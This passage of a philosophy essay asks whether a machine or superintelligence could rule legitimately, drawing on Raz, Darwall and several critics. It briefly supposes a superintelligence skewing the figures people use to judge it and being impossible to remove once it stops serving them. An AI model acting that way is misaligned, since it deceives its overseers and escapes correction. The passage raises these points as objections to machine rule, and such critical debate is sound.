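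A better program might still fail the second condition. Darwall argues that punishment is a way of holding someone responsible, and that the offender must be able to reasonably accept its justification. If that is right, a sentence is more than a penalty that an expert sets at the correct level, which supports Susienka's demand for a human decision. A judge could perhaps satisfy Darwall by adopting the program's recommended sentence as her own, if she were truly free to reject it. Susienka doubts that judges would often reject it, because of the pressure to conform. A printed table of recommended sentences could create the same pressure, so the worry isn't only about machines.

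A government claims authority over far more than any of these. Raz's conditions apply to one person and one matter at a time, so a machine that met them for flood control would not automatically meet them for schools or marriage. Rost describes how these limits could erode as a legislature sees the machine succeed in one area and votes to give it another, then another. Each vote would be democratic, and each new area might meet Raz's conditions, but people would end up deciding very little. The second condition can prevent this only if we apply it to the whole arrangement. It may not matter much whether people manage their own flood defenses, but it matters that they govern themselves in something. This seems to be why Amodei refuses to trade self-determination for better decisions.

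People would also struggle to know whether a machine government still met the first condition, because they would have to compare its results with what would have happened without it. Rost argues that a superintelligence would change the world too much for a reliable comparison, and could influence the figures people used to judge it. Placani raises a doubt that applies to human governments too. Even if people knew their rulers produced better results, they might have no way to weigh that gain against the value of deciding for themselves.

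On Raz's account, a ruler that stops serving people's reasons loses its authority, but it may keep its power. Sparrow's objection that people could never remove a superintelligence therefore still stands, and it would apply equally to a machine that reasoned exactly as people do.
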